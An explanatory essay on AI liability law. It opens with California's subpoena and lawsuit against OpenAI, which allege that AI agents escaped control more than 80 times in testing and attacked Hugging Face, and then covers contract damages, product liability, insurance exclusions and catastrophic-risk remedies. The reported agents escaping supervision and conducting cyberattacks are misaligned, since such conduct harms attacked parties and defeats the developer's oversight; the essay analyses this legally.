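California is examining whether existing law makes a developer responsible for what its agents do during testing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, in testing as well as after release. A subpoena only compels a company to provide information. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted that it did not mean investigators had found a violation.

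Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

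The allegation about removing protections is the weakest of these on its own, because a test of hacking ability can't measure much if the model refuses to hack. But a developer that removes protections depends entirely on containment and supervision, and the state's case is stronger on those, since OpenAI let the test continue after the monitoring alert in June. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each loss of control was.

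The state is relying on California's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger or obstruct the community as a whole. Neither was written for AI, and courts disagree about how far nuisance extends. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. If Bonta wins on the nuisance claim, a developer could be liable for dangerous testing even though nobody was physically hurt.

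The lawsuit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. For 80 incidents that would be only $200,000, but judges decide what counts as one violation, and the total could be far larger if they count each misleading statement to a customer. In 2022 a California court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were counted in a similar way. The state also wants OpenAI to be made to give up profits from the alleged practices, improve its monitoring and secure its testing environments, the last of which would do the most to prevent another attack.

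Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults.

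### What a business can recover under its contract

When a supplier breaks a contract, the buyer can recover only some losses, under a rule from the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill in Gloucester had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and the owners hired a carrier to take the shaft to be used as the pattern for a new one. The carrier was several days late, so the mill stood idle for longer. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because a mill might well have had a spare shaft and the carrier had no reason to foresee that the delay would keep the mill idle.

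Under the rule from that case, the buyer can recover two kinds of loss:

- loss that arises naturally from the breach, in the usual course of things;
- loss that both parties could reasonably have foreseen, when they made the contract, as a probable result of the breach.

If the booking software ignores urgent marks, the hospital can recover the cost of paying staff to rebook the scans, because that loss arises naturally from the breach. If the hospital also loses a research grant because it scanned too few patients by a deadline, it can recover that loss only if the supplier had reason to know about the grant when the parties signed the contract.

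Lawyers often call the second kind of loss "consequential", and English courts have usually used the word in that narrow sense. Under American sales law, consequential damage also includes personal injury caused by defective goods.

A customer may be unable to recover even a foreseeable loss, because suppliers' contracts commonly exclude consequential damages. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, exclude indirect and consequential damages and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business contract may have a similar cap. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for software and a fault costs it $5 million, a cap of one year's fees leaves the hospital to bear $4.8 million.

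Such clauses are arguably reasonable between businesses. A supplier with 1,000 hospital customers can't know what each one stands to lose, while each hospital can estimate its own losses and insure against them. A supplier that had to cover every loss would charge all its customers more. But the clauses also give the supplier less reason to prevent faults.

### When someone is injured

The law gives suppliers much less freedom to limit their liability for injuries than for commercial losses. Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets a seller exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. If consumer goods injure someone, courts presume the exclusion is unconscionable unless the seller shows otherwise. They make no such presumption for commercial losses. The section applies only to goods,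 so it may not cover a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, which may legally be a service.

Britain's rule is firmer. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, whatever the customer signed. The business can limit liability for other losses from negligence if the term is reasonable. Since 2015, a separate law has applied the same ban to consumer contracts. The injured person still has to prove negligence.

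Contracts also generally bind only the people who make them. The hospital's patient never agreed to the supplier's cap, so it would not normally prevent her from suing, though she would have difficulty proving her case.

### From negligence to product liability

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the supplier owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. The evidence of carelessness is likely to be in the supplier's test records and internal messages. She loses if the supplier tested the software as thoroughly as a reasonable company would and still missed the fault.

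Under product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It would be hard to argue that booking software that ignores urgent marks meets that standard.

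Damage that can be compensated under the directive includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. The last matters for chatbots, although ordinary distress would not qualify. A developer can also be liable for a defect introduced in a later update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still under its control. It cannot use a contract to exclude this liability to an injured person.

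The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The supplier can try to rebut each presumption.

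These rules would help the hospital patient more than the family of someone who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, because the effect of a late scan is much easier to show than the effect of a conversation. The preamble to the directive also says that information is not a product, and developers will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information. Courts have not decided this yet. The EU had planned a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

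#### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American courts have long distinguished between a product and the ideas it contains. In 1991 a federal appeal court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. The court held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In a later case, a woman sued the makers of a program used to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. In 2020 another appeal court decided that the program was not a product under New Jersey law.

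A federal judge in Florida took a different view in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its messages. That distinction is useful but hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with a suicidal user is also part of the design, but it appears only in the chatbot's messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

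If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the families suing OpenAI can still try to prove that the company was careless.

### Why insurers are worried

Insurance can determine whether an injured person receives the money a court awards. Many American insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, which since January 2026 has offered them optional clauses that exclude injuries and other losses arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed wording would have barred claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

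Insurers fear one large loss less than many losses from the same mistake. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not an error by one AI supplier that produced 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

If each failure at the 1,000 hospitals leads to a $1 million claim and one hospital fails in an average year, an insurer can cover them all for about $1,000 each a year plus its costs. But if all the hospitals share one fault, the insurer could owe $1 billion in a single year. It has to keep that money available or buy cover from someone else, and either makes the insurance much more expensive.

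Exclusions leave the loss with the hospital, and with the patients if the hospital can't pay. They also remove a useful check, because an insurer that covers a risk wants to know how its customer tests and supervises the software. Munich Re, however, has sold cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than promised, and better incident reports would help other insurers set a price.

### Does liability make developers careful?

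The case for liability is that it makes the developer pay for harm it can prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents one death a year. A developer that expects to pay $14 million for that death (roughly the value the US Department of Transportation places on preventing one) saves money by adding the safeguard. The developer, which knows the system best, therefore has a reason to look for safeguards even if no official knows they exist.

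Liability gives developers an incentive to add safeguards only if victims find out what happened and can prove it. If only one death in ten leads to a successful claim, the developer expects to pay $1.4 million a year and saves $3.6 million by leaving the safeguard out. Incident reports and court-ordered disclosure therefore strengthen the incentive as well as helping the victims. Excessive or unpredictable liability can also do harm. Because a developer must compensate the people its system injures but isn't paid for the lives it saves, it may withdraw a system that prevents more deaths than it causes.

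A more serious objection is that a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a system with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. Liability alone therefore gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though everyone else's expected loss is $900 million a year. Its executives may still be more cautious for other reasons.

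Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the example, $900 million of the expected yearly harm has no effect on the developer's decisions. If the system also causes ten such smaller incidents each year, an extra $90 million in damages for each would add up to that amount. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive damages more than about nine times the actual loss.

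Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, so that part of the money exists before anything goes wrong. American nuclear operators are already insured this way. Each must buy insurance for its own site, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, which makes a total of roughly $16 billion available. Beyond that sum, Congress would have to decide who pays. A similar fund for AI would need insurers to cover the kind of shared failure that some of them are now trying to exclude.
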